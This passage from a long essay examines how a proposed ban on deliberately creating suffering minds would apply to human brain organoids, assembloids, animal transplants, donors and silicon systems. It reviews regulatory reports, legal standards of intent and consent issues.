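Birch also led a 2021 review that used a different kind of test to assess the evidence on sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It had eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. They include having neurons that detect harm, having brain regions that combine information from different senses, trading off a threat against a reward, and seeking a painkiller when injured. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the review influenced the legal protection of these animals, and cites it as an example of what a framework can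 do.

The Stanford pain assembloid clearly meets the first of those criteria. It probably fails the second because it takes in only one kind of signal, and it can't meet the behavioural ones because it can't act. Its low score is therefore weaker evidence against sentience than a crab's would be, since a crab that never guards a wound had the chance to do so.

### Limits borrowed from animals and fetuses

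Birch and Heather Browning proposed in 2021 that animal research laws should cover organoids. They argued that uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient should not delay proportionate protection from severe threats to its welfare, and saw no reason to treat tissue differently.

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 shows what this would involve. The institution, the researcher and the project each need a licence, and an ethics body reviews the project first. Researchers must replace animals where they can, use as few as possible and refine their procedures to reduce harm. A laboratory working with a candidate organoid would presumably have to explain why simpler tissue wouldn't do, how many organoids it needed and how it would limit any distress.

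Extending the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 to human organoids would make use of existing inspectors, forms and case law. But the Act covers only living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods, so Parliament would have to amend it first. Inspection would also be harder, because vets can often tell that a mouse is in pain from how it moves or eats, and tissue in a dish shows no similar signs. Legal recognition of sentience doesn't guarantee protection in the laboratory either. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises crabs and lobsters as sentient, but the 1986 Act still excludes them. A licence under the 1986 Act can also permit some suffering when the expected benefit is large enough, so extending it would be an alternative to the ban, not a way of enforcing it.

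Koplin and Savulescu propose that extra restrictions, modelled on those for animal research, should begin once an organoid resembles a fetal brain at about 20 weeks, the earliest age at which they think consciousness is plausible. This gives laboratories a numerical threshold, which neither of Birch's proposals does.

Age is a fair guide to the state of a fetus's whole brain because the cortex, thalamus and brainstem develop together. It is a poorer guide for an organoid, which can have old cells of one kind and none of another. An age limit would cover the oldest cortical organoids even though they have no brainstem, but it would not cover the young multi-region organoid from Kathuria's laboratory, which has midbrain and hindbrain tissue.

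| Tissue | Age limit of 20 weeks | Brainstem rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid at 300 days | Covers it | Doesn't cover it |
| Multi-region organoid at 60 days | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it yet, but it has some of the right tissue |
| Stanford pain assembloid | Probably doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |
| Human organoid in a newborn rat's brain | Depends on how far it has matured | May cover it, if it connects to the rat's brainstem |

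The brainstem rule seems better than the age limit because it is based on a reason to think tissue might feel something, while age is only a proxy for such reasons. The age limit would also cover a lot of ordinary research, because most organoids resemble second-trimester brain tissue and 20 weeks falls in the middle of that trimester.

### Early reassurance

The first major review came in 2021 from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* covered the science, ethics and existing oversight. The committee, led by neuroscientist Joshua Sanes and physician and ethicist Bernard Lo, thought it extremely unlikely that organoids would be aware, have emotions or feel pain in the foreseeable future. It therefore gave them no more moral standing than other human neural tissue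 in a dish, but said people should revisit the question as organoids became more complex.

The committee named no size, age or other feature that should prompt a new review, and nobody is responsible for conducting one. According to Stanford's report on the Asilomar conference, several participants pointed out that the Academies produce such reports only when someone pays for them, and may never write another on organoids. The Academies' reassurance is now five years old and predates DishBrain, the four-part pain assembloid and the 2022 experiments with newborn rats.

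The International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's professional body, also published new guidelines in 2021. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun chaired the subcommittee on organoids and on animals carrying human cells. The guidelines are not law, but many funders require or encourage researchers to follow them, and journals check that they have. The guidelines sort stem-cell research into categories, including work that laboratories need only report, work that needs specialised review, and work that nobody should do.

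Under the society's rule, researchers need only report work on organoids in a dish. The society gave as its reason that there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception in such tissue, but it warned researchers to watch for problems as they kept organoids for longer or joined them together. A 2025 update on embryo models made from stem cells did not change the rule for organoids. As Stanford's report notes, the rule applies however complex the tissue is. It therefore requires no more scrutiny of a four-part assembloid with a pain pathway than of a month-old cortical organoid.

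The conference participants also had doubts about relying on the society because it has made only three substantial revisions to its guidelines in 18 years. Some thought a question such as the emergence of sentience might fall outside its expertise.

### Why Nuffield would wait

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, asked what form of regulation would suit neural organoids in the United Kingdom. Its working group had eight members under Emily Jackson, a law professor at the London School of Economics. The members included a psychiatrist, a specialist in brain imaging, a representative of the charity Parkinson's UK, and Madeline Lancaster, first author of the 2013 organoid paper. The group met seven times between August 2025 and February 2026 and reported in May.

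The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It described them as models of the brain and its parts, "not actual brains". It concluded that covering them in primary legislation now would be premature and disproportionate to the problems the field faces, and that organoids may never become complex enough to need it.

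The Council's reasoning is partly that Parliament legislates slowly and finds statutes hard to change, while the science moves fast and unpredictably. A law written for one technology could soon be out of date, or could miss a closely related technology with the same problems. The Council also sees a danger in waiting too long, because a shocking experiment might provoke a hasty and badly drafted law. It therefore wants the government to prepare options now that could apply to several new biotechnologies, so that ministers can act quickly if the evidence changes.

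This reasoning is stronger against some laws than others. Licensing every organoid would burden many laboratories to prevent something that hardly anyone thinks is happening. A law that banned only sentient organoids would not affect any that exist now, according to the Council's own finding. Its drawbacks would be that researchers who joined several organoids might not know whether they had broken it, and that a poor definition of sentience would be hard to correct.

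Until legislation is needed, the Council recommends guidance. Tissue banks, regulators, funders, journal editors and neuroscience groups would agree on a definition of sentience for organoids and on features that call for a closer ethical review. The Council offers a first list of factors:

- the tissue itself, if its complexity is comparable to that of humans or of protected animals
- the set-up, if the tissue can interact with the outside world through a body or a computer, or if researchers implant it in an animal at a sensitive stage of development
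- the aim, if researchers want to enhance cognition or reproduce responses to pain.

A project that meets one of these descriptions would get extra scrutiny, but the Council stresses that this would not mean the work was wrong or should stop.

The Council's list of factors is useful because it already covers real experiments. The Stanford assembloid reproduces responses to pain, and an organoid in a closed loop interacts with the outside world. Both would go to review under the Council's factors, but would only need to be reported under the stem-cell society's guidelines.

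But the guidance might not reach the companies that sell access to living neurons. The Council notes that a growing share of organoid research takes place in the private sector, which may have no established ethics review. FinalSpark, for example, doesn't require users of its Neuroplatform to disclose what they intend to do with the organoids, so a reviewer might not know the aim of an experiment.

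The plan for monitoring organoid research has a similar gap. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that every British institution, academic or commercial, log its organoid projects, and that biobanks, funders and regulators discuss a central collection of data. One purpose of that collection is to show when legislation has become necessary. But the Council accepts that no regulator is an obvious home for a national register, and that nobody could compel laboratories to contribute without legislation. So the evidence that would justify a law may be hard to gather without one. A statute that only required registration would solve this with little burden, and the Council's case against regulating organoids as such doesn't really apply to it.

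### The argument from consistency

Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, give the fullest argument against a flat prohibition. They write as the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, whose scientists, philosophers, ethicists and lawyers met in Singapore for two days in November 2024 to look for points of agreement. The paper's six joint first authors include Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs and Julian Koplin. Savulescu was one of the meeting's two organisers.

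The group thinks current organoids are "very likely to lack the complexity required for sentience". It adds that the Stanford pain assembloid makes planning ahead more important. It also suggests paying particular attention to organoids that reproduce the brain's reward pathways, which it thinks would be necessary for suffering.

The group argues that it would be inconsistent to forbid research on an organoid just because it might be sentient while accepting harmful experiments on mice, which are certainly sentient, and on bees, which may be. It also argues that a prohibition could do harm if it pushed researchers back to using animals that suffer more than the organoids would have.

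Someone could instead be consistent by also opposing harmful research on mice. Ishida and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside for practical reasons. That is fair for a group advising on organoid policy, but it doesn't answer the ban's strongest supporters. The ban's text isn't limited to organoids, and laboratories deliberately breed mice for experiments that hurt them. Defending the ban on principle therefore means accepting that it covers those mice, which gives anyone who finds that absurd a reason to doubt the ban.

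The group recommends proportionality rather than a prohibition, with four conditions taken from the ethicist Göran Hermerén. The aim of the research must be important, and the method must be relevant to that aim, the most favourable option available, and not excessive. The closer an organoid comes to sentience, the stronger the justification must be, but the group sets no point at which research must stop.

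If a pain assembloid became a sentience candidate, a team looking for a safer painkiller could argue that its aim was important and that rats were a worse option. A company that wanted to use the same tissue as a computer would struggle to meet the third condition, since a silicon chip can do the job and, if it runs ordinary software, is far less likely to suffer. Kagan's own industry would therefore find the conditions hard to meet if its tissue ever became a candidate. The group acknowledges that it did not discuss computing applications at length, and says it chose to settle the foundations first. As a result, it wrote least about the use in which one of its lead authors has a commercial interest.

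Ishida and colleagues define sentience by good and bad feelings, whereas the DishBrain paper defined it by responsiveness. They warn that some organoid researchers use the word differently. Kagan's participation is helpful here because a company scientist and a group of ethicists have now agreed in print on a definition.

### Asilomar and the missing thresholds

In November 2025, *Science* published *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research*, by Sergiu Pasca, Paola Arlotta, the former *Nature* editor Philip Campbell and others. They called for a continuing international process to watch and guide the field, with guidance that could change as quickly as the science. Researchers, ethicists, lawyers, journalists and patient advocates discussed this proposal at the Asilomar conference on November 10–12, which the Dana Foundation and a Stanford neuroscience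 institute funded.

Brie Linkenhoker, who led the design of the conference, wrote the September 2026 report. It summarises discussions whose participants spoke on condition that nobody would quote them by name. Its findings are therefore her account of where the experts seemed to agree, not a text that a committee negotiated and signed.

Stanford's report is slightly more guarded than the others. It judges current organoids "unlikely" to be able to suffer because of their missing connections, senses and movement. But it adds that a lack of evidence doesn't guarantee that they lack the capacity, and uses the comparison with honeybees to argue for monitoring them.

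Several participants wanted systematic monitoring to begin now, while the risk is still theoretical. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience, and tracking features such as sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli, or signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. They also wanted "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would require a laboratory to undergo an ethics review instead of just reporting its work. This would close the gap in the stem-cell society's guidelines.

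The conference did not say what the triggers should be. The report leaves that question to academic researchers, who would work on it separately so that it doesn't delay the practical guidance. A small team is supposed to draft guidelines over two to three years, covering animals that receive human tissue, donor consent, research with military uses, communication with the public, and the move to treating patients, but not organoid sentience. The delay is understandable, since nobody knows where to set a threshold for sentience, but the first international guidelines may arrive around 2028 or 2029 without one, even though this is the question that worries the public most.

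Participants generally preferred "light touch", "flexible" guidance to binding rules. They feared that a bureaucratic system would lose the support of scientists, and patient advocates did not want the research to slow down. Some suggested an advisory body that could recommend regulation if guidance failed. The report also warns against prohibiting research on the basis of speculation, but acknowledges that, given the same uncertainty, nobody can be confident that troubling capacities will never emerge.

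### How far the agreement goes

| Group | Authors and task | Finding on sentience | When to look more closely | What it declines to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academies, 2021 | Expert committee reviewing science, ethics and oversight | Extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future | As organoids become more complex | Name a threshold |
| International Society for Stem Cell Research, 2021 and 2025 | Professional body setting standards for its field | No evidence of consciousness or pain | No trigger for organoids in a dish | Require review of organoids in a dish |
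| Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026 | Eight-member group advising on British regulation | Organoids lack the necessary complexity | Complex tissue, links to the outside world, aims such as reproducing pain responses | Recommend legislation now |
| Ishida and colleagues, 2026 | Asia Pacific group seeking a consensus on ethics and law | Very likely lack the necessary complexity | Sliding scale, with stronger justification nearer to sentience | Support outright prohibition, or choose between statute and guidelines |
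| Stanford, 2026 | Report on a conference about international oversight | Unlikely | Combinations of size, complexity and function, not yet defined | Set the triggers, or propose binding rules |

The agreement among these five groups is good evidence that their view of present-day organoids is mainstream, but weaker evidence that it is right, because the groups are not independent. Hyun, who worked on the 2021 guidelines, and the Nuffield Council's associate director for research and policy were both at Asilomar. Ishida and colleagues cite the 2021 guidelines to support their own finding. All five groups also rely on the same few arguments about organoids' missing parts and lack of a body, so if those arguments are wrong, all five are probably wrong.

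None of the groups states its judgement as a probability. "Very unlikely" might mean one chance in twenty or one in a million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for comparison, defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Most people who support the ban would be alarmed by a one-in-twenty chance that an industry is creating suffering minds, but not by a one-in-a-million chance.

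Giving probabilities as numbers would also show how risk adds up across many dishes. Suppose that each of FinalSpark's first 1,000 organoids had a separate 1% chance of being able to suffer. The chance that at least one could suffer would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, so the company would almost certainly have created a mind the ban is meant to prevent. But the organoids are very similar, so the uncertainty is about whether organoids of that type can suffer at all. If there is a 1% chance that they can, there is a 99% chance that the company has created no such mind and a 1% chance that it has created a thousand. The second case is a small risk if the ban is concerned with whether anyone breaks it, but the two cases are equally bad if it is concerned with the amount of suffering, because the expected number of sufferers is ten in both.

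These percentages are only illustrations. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the real ones, which is the best argument for a threshold based on features a laboratory can observe.

China has come closest to adopting one. Its national science ethics committee issued guidelines for organoid research in April 2025, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics believes are the first to focus on organoids. Ishida and colleagues describe them as requiring real-time electrical monitoring and caps on complexity to prevent consciousness from emerging. But the guidelines set no quantitative thresholds, according to the English-language commentary on which both groups rely. Each ethics committee is therefore left to choose its own cap. No one knows which electrical pattern should make a laboratory stop.

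Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, has taken much the same position as the Nuffield Council on the choice between law and guidance. In 2023 it judged existing rules adequate for organoids in a dish and recommended continued monitoring, with specialised review for transplants into animal brains. Supporters of guidance at Asilomar expected funders to make compliance a condition of grants and journals to ask for proof of ethics review. This could work well for universities, but it would have little effect on a company that has private investors and announces its results in a video, as Cortical Labs did with Doom. If commercial use keeps growing, the case for law will become stronger even if the tissue doesn't change.

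The ban would probably work best with two thresholds. A low one would send tissue to review, and the Nuffield Council's list of factors would be enough for that, because an unnecessary review does little harm. A much higher one would forbid the work, and the brainstem rule is the best proposal for it so far. The Stanford pain assembloid would go to review and then presumably continue. If the team added tissue that gave the whole circuit a sleep-wake cycle and responded to its needs, the ban would apply, even though nobody could show that the assembloid felt anything. Some of the work the ban stopped would turn out to be harmless, and patients with chronic pain would be among the people who lost out.

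## Who would count as deliberately creating a suffering mind

Even with a threshold for which organoids the ban protects, we still have to decide who has broken it. Suppose that an assembloid with a working brainstem counted as a mind, and that something hurt it. A donor gave the cells, a bank stored them, one laboratory grew the parts, another joined them, and a customer on another continent wrote the code that sent the pulses. The ban applies only to someone who "deliberately created" the mind. Depending on how we read that phrase, it covers most of these people, one or two of them, or nobody.

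### What a maker has to intend

Everyone who grows an organoid does so deliberately, since nobody feeds a culture for months by accident. If that were enough, the ban would condemn a researcher whose tissue unexpectedly turned out to feel pain, which seems unfair when no test could have warned her. So "deliberately" has to apply to the suffering as well as the growing. Criminal law has three standards that might fit:

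- **Aim.** The maker wants the suffering, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- **Foresight.** The maker doesn't want the suffering but is practically certain that it will happen. Someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but English law lets a jury treat this as intention.
- **Recklessness.** The maker knows that the tissue might suffer, has no good enough reason to take the risk, and goes ahead.

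In ordinary speech, doing something "deliberately" usually means aiming to do it. The word sometimes covers people who only foresee the result, but hardly ever people who are reckless. We wouldn't say that a drunk driver deliberately hit a cyclist. A foresight standard would rarely apply to tissue in a dish, because nobody has a test for whether an organoid suffers, so nobody can be practically certain that it does. Unless the ban covers recklessness, it will reach only people who want the tissue to suffer.

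| Person | Aims at suffering | Foresees suffering | Ignores a known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist modelling pain to find painkillers | Only if the experiment needs felt pain | Not at present | Yes, if she adds circuits for unpleasantness and takes no precautions |
| Company scaling up cultures for computing | No | Not at present | Yes, if it has a credible warning and carries on |
| Customer who rents neurons and doesn't disclose the use | Only if malicious | Not at present | Possibly, but may know little about the tissue |
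| Donor whose cells someone used | No | No | Rarely, because few donors know of the use |

Most pain research needs only the nerve signals. But a scientist looking for a drug that removes the unpleasantness of pain and leaves the signal would need tissue in which the signal was unpleasant. She would be aiming to create suffering as a means to an end, like a researcher who injects capsaicin into a mouse's paw. A ban that covered only people who aim to create suffering would therefore apply to her, though she may have the best reason for making such tissue, but not to a company that never considered whether its tissue could suffer.

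A company that builds living-neuron computers doesn't need the neurons to feel anything. Under a recklessness standard, its liability would depend on what it knows, which gives it a reason not to find out whether they do. It could, for example, never check its cultures for a sleep-wake cycle. Courts in several countries treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company suspected something. A duty to monitor the tissue would work better, because a company that has to make recordings can't easily plead ignorance of them.

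With remote access, FinalSpark knows what its organoids are but doesn't ask what users want them for, while users know their own purpose but have never seen the tissue. If a user's code sent an organoid strong pulses for a week, each side could truthfully say that it didn't know what the other knew. A customer who set out to torment an organoid would intend to cause suffering, but he would break the ban only if the tissue could suffer, which present tissue probably can't, or if the ban also covered attempts.

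### Growing, joining, feeding, connecting and copying

The word "create" is also hard to apply, because a person can affect whether a mind exists without growing anything. A reasonable test is whether the mind would have existed without that person's action.

Joining organoids easily passes the test. If four organoids can't feel anything separately but can when joined, the person who joined them made the mind. The laboratory that supplied them may have grown thousands of similar organoids for harmless work, and it would be odd to blame the laboratory unless it knew what the buyer planned.

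Whether keeping tissue alive counts as creating a mind is less clear. If an organoid became sentient in its third year, whoever fed it through that year did bring a mind into existence. Feeding it after that only maintains the mind, and stopping would kill it. The ban forbids creating such a mind but doesn't specify what anyone owes to one that already exists, including whether to keep it alive. Researchers afraid of being caught could hide a breach most quickly by throwing the dish away.

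Connecting tissue to a game could also count as creating a suffering mind. On Croxford and Bayne's view, an organoid that has spent a year in a closed loop, where its firing changes the signals it receives, is a better candidate for consciousness than an isolated one. If so, the person who closed the loop would have done more to create the mind than the person who grew the cells. On a remote platform, the customer's code determines whether the loop is closed. So the customer could be a creator or only a user, depending on the theory of consciousness.

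The standards of intention matter most when one laboratory copies another's protocol. Suppose that a laboratory grows a new kind of assembloid, finds a sleep-wake cycle and responses to the tissue's needs, and publishes the result. It had no warning, so it hasn't ignored a risk. Any laboratory that repeats the work has read the paper and so has been warned. The ban would therefore excuse the original experiment but forbid replications, even though others need to check a surprising result. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also reports that laboratories struggle to reproduce an organoid's size and structure, so a team that copied the protocol faithfully might get tissue with none of the worrying features. A sensible version of the ban would allow replication under close supervision, but the word "ever" seems to rule out exceptions.

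### Changing a mind that already exists

Transplantation is the hardest case for the word "create", because the animal can already suffer before anyone touches it.

In 2018 Abed Mansour and colleagues at the Salk Institute put human brain organoids into the brains of adult mice with immune systems too weak to reject them. The human neurons grew fibres into several parts of the mouse brain, and recordings suggested that they had formed working connections there.

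Omer Revah, Sergiu Pasca and colleagues at Stanford went further in 2022 by using rats only a few days old, whose brains were still forming connections. They placed cortical organoids in the part of the brain that registers touch. Within a few months the human tissue filled about a third of one side of the brain, and its neurons had grown much larger than similar ones in a dish. Many of them fired when the researchers bent the rat's whiskers. The team had also made some of the human cells sensitive to blue light, and trained the rats by giving them water when the light activated those cells. After about two weeks the rats licked at the spout when the blue light came on, so activity in the human cells was guiding their behavior.

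The team looked for seizures and for problems with movement and memory, and found none. That is reassuring, though such tests could miss a change in how things feel to the rat. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites the concern that a transplant could cause a new kind of pain that would be hard to detect, and a recommendation that researchers systematically monitor the animals for unusual behaviour. According to Stanford's report, participants at Asilomar raised the possibility of confusion or distress if human tissue is organised in a way that conflicts with the animal's own brain. They also disagreed about whether making an animal more "human" is wrong in itself. Some thought it would cross an important boundary, while others thought that only the animal's capacities matter, wherever they come from. The ban fits the second view better because it covers only suffering.

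Transplantation could also undo the main reassurance about the sensory-pathway assembloid, which is that it lacks the circuits for unpleasantness. If a laboratory implanted an assembloid with the overactive Nav1.7 channel in a rat, where it could connect to the rat's circuits for unpleasantness, the assembloid's constant waves of activity might well hurt the animal.

On a narrow reading of the ban, nobody creates a suffering mind by transplanting human neural tissue into a rat's brain, so the ban doesn't apply. On a broad reading, the ban applied as soon as somebody bred the rat for brain surgery, and the human tissue makes no difference. Neither reading addresses people's worry that the operation might change what the animal can feel.

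Supporters could extend the ban to anyone who deliberately changes a mind so that it can suffer more, or in new ways. This would cover the worrying transplants, but it would also cover standard pain research in which scientists injure a rat's nerve to make it oversensitive. It might even forbid a good treatment. In a 2023 experiment described by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, human organoids repaired stroke damage in mice and restored lost function, while separate cells from the same organoids did not. If doctors could one day use this to restore feeling to a patient's numb arm, they would also restore the capacity to feel pain in it. Supporters would need to limit the extension to changes made against the interests of the one changed, and that would require the weighing of harms and benefits that a flat ban was meant to avoid.

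Ordinary animal-research review already does such weighing. Stanford's report notes that American animal-care committees judge whether a procedure causes acceptable suffering to a species whose capacities they assume are fixed, but a transplant might alter those capacities. Some participants therefore wanted a broader review to ask whether an experiment could change what an animal is able to feel, which behaviour should end the experiment, and whether primates need special protection. At least one group has already put human organoids into primates. *Experts met to discuss the ethics of using organoids in research*, Hamilton's report for the American broadcaster NPR, says that Insoo Hyun's immediate concern is protecting research animals. Twenty years ago people feared that human neural stem cells would give animals human-like minds. Those cells mostly failed to thrive, but organoids do thrive.

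Many organoids that never leave the dish also depend on animals. Laboratories often support the growing tissue with Matrigel, a gel that manufacturers extract from mouse tumours. According to figures in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics's report, one mouse yields about 6.3 millilitres, enough for 64 to 192 organoids. A thousand organoids would therefore take roughly 5 to 16 mice. Foresight is a realistic standard for those mice, because growing large tumours in animals predictably harms them. A ban applied as worded would therefore cover the production of the gel long before it covered the organoids.

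### What present law catches

British law regulates how researchers obtain and use a donor's cells, but it stops at about the point where they start growing an organoid. Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act 2004 after hospitals had kept dead patients' organs without proper consent. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains, the Act requires consent for taking, storing and using a donor's skin or blood in research, and a regulator licenses the places that do it. The Act no longer applies once a laboratory has turned the cells into a stem-cell line. The separate embryo regulator's authority also ends when somebody derives a cell line. A steering committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank reviews projects on embryonic lines under a code that isn't legally binding, and nobody has to deposit lines made from adult cells in the bank.

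The Council's survey of Germany, the United States and China found a similar pattern in the first two:

| Country | Source of the cells | Organoid in a dish | Organoid in an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Consent and licences for donated tissue, licences for embryo research | No statute | Licence under the 1986 animal-research Act |
| Germany | Embryonic lines only if they date from before May 2007, with approval for each project | No specific statute | Animal welfare law |
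| United States | Federal money only for approved embryonic lines | Largely unregulated at federal level | Committee review for most publicly funded work |
| China | Stricter rules on storing and sharing material | Ethical guidelines with specialist committees and monitoring | Guidelines call for limits on mixing human and animal cells |

Germany has the strictest rules on where cells come from. Its Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime to create embryos for research. Its Stem Cell Act allows work only on imported embryonic stem cell lines created before a cutoff date, and the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency, must approve each project. None of this applies to induced pluripotent stem cells, which can be made from a blood sample. A German laboratory could therefore make a four-part pain assembloid from those cells without a licence, but would need one to make a harmless retina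 from an embryonic line.

Most American restrictions depend on who funds the research. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, and the National Institutes of Health funds work on embryonic lines only if they came from surplus IVF embryos with proper consent. Its 2009 guidelines also bar funding for putting human pluripotent cells, including induced ones, into very early primate embryos, but they have no similar rule for putting an organoid into a newborn or adult animal. The Animal Welfare Act, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists among the laws governing animal procedures, excludes rats and mice bred for research, the species used in nearly all organoid transplants. A separate federal policy requires publicly funded laboratories to protect those animals, but a company using its own money might not have to.

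Of the four, only China's guidelines require researchers to check neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness, by recording electrical activity and looking for other biological markers. Donors get a chance to opt in again when the research takes an unexpected turn. These are ethical guidelines rather than a criminal statute, and they don't address a laboratory's intent.

These systems handle transplantation best, because inspectors already oversee animal experiments. But the British guidance still relies on a 2011 report by the Academy of Medical Sciences, which sorts experiments into three categories: those that need only the ordinary licence, those that also need specialist scrutiny, and those that nobody should do. Work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way falls in the middle category. The report doesn't define "human-like" or mention organoids,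 and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the Home Office to update the guidance.

No rule in any of the four countries would clearly apply to a company that scaled up a sentient neural culture, even if it knew the culture was sentient. China's guidelines come closest, because a laboratory that followed them would at least have looked for signs of sentience.

### Donors who don't know

A donor is the least likely of the four people to be a deliberate creator, and may have a complaint against the others. In July 2026 a group of researchers argued in *Nature* that people who give tissue for biomedical research often don't learn that it could end up in a biocomputer, including a commercial one. According to Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the article, the group sees this as a more immediate issue than consciousness.

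This can happen because many tissue banks use broad consent, which permits unspecified future research. The *Nature* group thinks broad consent may not cover engineering. Its main example is the Havasupai, a Native American people whose members gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s. They sued after learning that researchers had also used it to study mental illness and the tribe's ancestry. Arizona State University settled in 2010 and returned the samples. Returning samples would not work as a remedy for a cell line that a bank had already copied and sent to dozens of laboratories.

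Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports that the group wants independent committees to oversee biocomputing and gives three options for obtaining cells, in order of preference. Researchers should create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If they can't, they should ask earlier donors for consent. If that is also impossible, an ethics committee should decide whether to use an existing line. The last option may become the most common, because laboratories often can't identify or contact the donors of older samples.

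Surveys give the proposal some support. In *Public perceptions and expectations*, a European study of attitudes to organoids in general, only 7 of 51 participants chose broad consent without limits. The group was small, and spending a day discussing organoids may have made participants more cautious than typical donors. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* finds that many people oppose broad consent. However, the survey description emphasised that an institution might make brain organoids from participants' cells without their knowledge, which probably encouraged refusals. *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, a review of 13 studies by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, finds that people tend to worry more about practical matters such as commercialisation and consent than about consciousness.

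An alternative is to ask for specific consent, and Hank Greely told Undark that particularly controversial research needs "something more than just a blanket consent". But organoids live for years, and *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* in The Scientist notes that an academic project may find a commercial use in that time. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* argues that uncertainty about consciousness undermines both kinds of consent. A bank can't describe studies that nobody has planned, and a researcher with a definite plan still can't tell the donor whether the tissue might become conscious. Some systems let donors update their choices over the years, but these cost money, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found mixed evidence on whether donors want further contact.

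Consent wouldn't excuse anybody under the ban. Donors can agree to the use of their own cells, but they can't consent on behalf of a mind that grows from them, any more than parents can consent to someone hurting their child. A donor who signed a form warning that the tissue might one day be sentient would have knowingly accepted that risk. If "create" covered supplying the cells, the best-informed donors would be the most exposed to liability, and fewer people would donate. The simplest solution would be to exempt donors outright.

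### Missing records

To enforce any version of the ban, an inspector would need to know which cell line the tissue came from, who joined it to what, how long it lived, which signals it received and what each person knew at the time. No one in Britain collects this information. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that researchers don't have to register basic organoid research even with their own institutions, so a university may not know how many such projects it has. Published papers don't fill the gap, since a group of leading scientists was still asking in 2025 for studies to report their cell lines and culture conditions in detail.

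Tracing an organoid back to its donor is also difficult. An organoid carries its donor's genes, so it can never be fully anonymous, but laboratories don't routinely hold information about whose tissue a line came from. Donors have the right to withdraw consent, but doing so may achieve nothing once their tissue has become a cell line.

Each standard of intention needs different evidence. A grant application may state a laboratory's aim. Recklessness is harder to prove, because the inspector has to find the warning and show that the right person saw it. Laboratories with ethics committees, minutes and careful notes would be much easier to convict than those without written records, so the most careful people would face the greatest risk of conviction.

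Remote platforms could be an exception. Every pulse a customer sends to a rented organoid goes through the provider's software, which could store the code, the recordings and the date for each dish at little cost. The records would lack only the customer's purpose, which the provider could ask for on a form. Customers could lie, but a false answer would be evidence of what they knew.

A workable law would probably punish poor record-keeping directly. Proving that a company failed to log its cultures is easy and doesn't require deciding whether a culture was in pain. Punishing that failure would also remove the advantage of not looking for signs of suffering. The penalty would be mild compared with the wrong the ban is meant to prevent, but inspectors could impose it.

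Even with good records, a ban would be hard to enforce across borders. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that British tissue banks refuse requests from abroad when the stated use would be illegal or ethically unacceptable in Britain. This works only if applicants tell the truth, and it doesn't cover cell lines that have already left the country. A customer in one country can send pulses to an organoid in Switzerland grown from the cells of a donor in a third. Unless all three countries had the same rule, the parties could arrange for each step to take place where it was legal.

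## Living neurons and silicon under the same rule

The ban does not mention what a mind is made of, so it would protect a suffering silicon chip as well as a suffering organoid. Lawmakers could keep that neutral wording, or limit the ban to either living tissue or silicon. The choice depends partly on whether silicon could suffer, which philosophers have argued about for half a century.

### The argument for neutral wording

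The usual argument for treating both materials alike runs as follows:

1. Whether something suffers depends on how its parts work together, that is, on what each part does in response to the others.
2. Silicon parts could work together in the same way as neurons.
3. So if a brain suffers, a silicon system with the same workings would suffer too.
4. Suffering is equally bad in any material, so a ban on creating it should cover both.

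The claim about workings is known as functionalism, which *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) describes as the view that a system's functional or computational properties are essential for consciousness and its physical material is not. Anaesthetics give it some support, because they end experience by changing how brain cells signal to one another while leaving the cells in place. But every brain that anyone has anaesthetised was alive, so this evidence shows that workings matter without showing whether living material matters too.

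In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for including silicon. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with tiny chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour can't change and she still says that a burn hurts. If silicon could not feel, her pain would have to fade or vanish at some point while she sincerely insisted that it was as bad as ever. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the pain would remain.

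This argument depends on a subject who could be wrong about her own pain, but an organoid makes no judgements about itself. If a laboratory replaced its neurons with chips and some faint feeling disappeared, the organoid would not be mistaken about what it felt, so the result would not be absurd in the same way. The case that a silicon copy of a suffering organoid would also suffer is therefore weaker than the same case for a person.

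Functionalism also doesn't imply that any existing machine suffers. A language model that writes "that hurts" produces the same words as a person by a very different process, and functionalists care about the process. A faithful simulation of a whole human brain would be a good candidate for suffering, but nobody can build one.

Supporters of the ban can prefer neutral wording without accepting functionalism, though. A ban on creating suffering minds in any material would never properly apply to silicon if silicon can't suffer, while a ban limited to living tissue would miss silicon if it can. This argument depends only on the moral premise, which few people reject.

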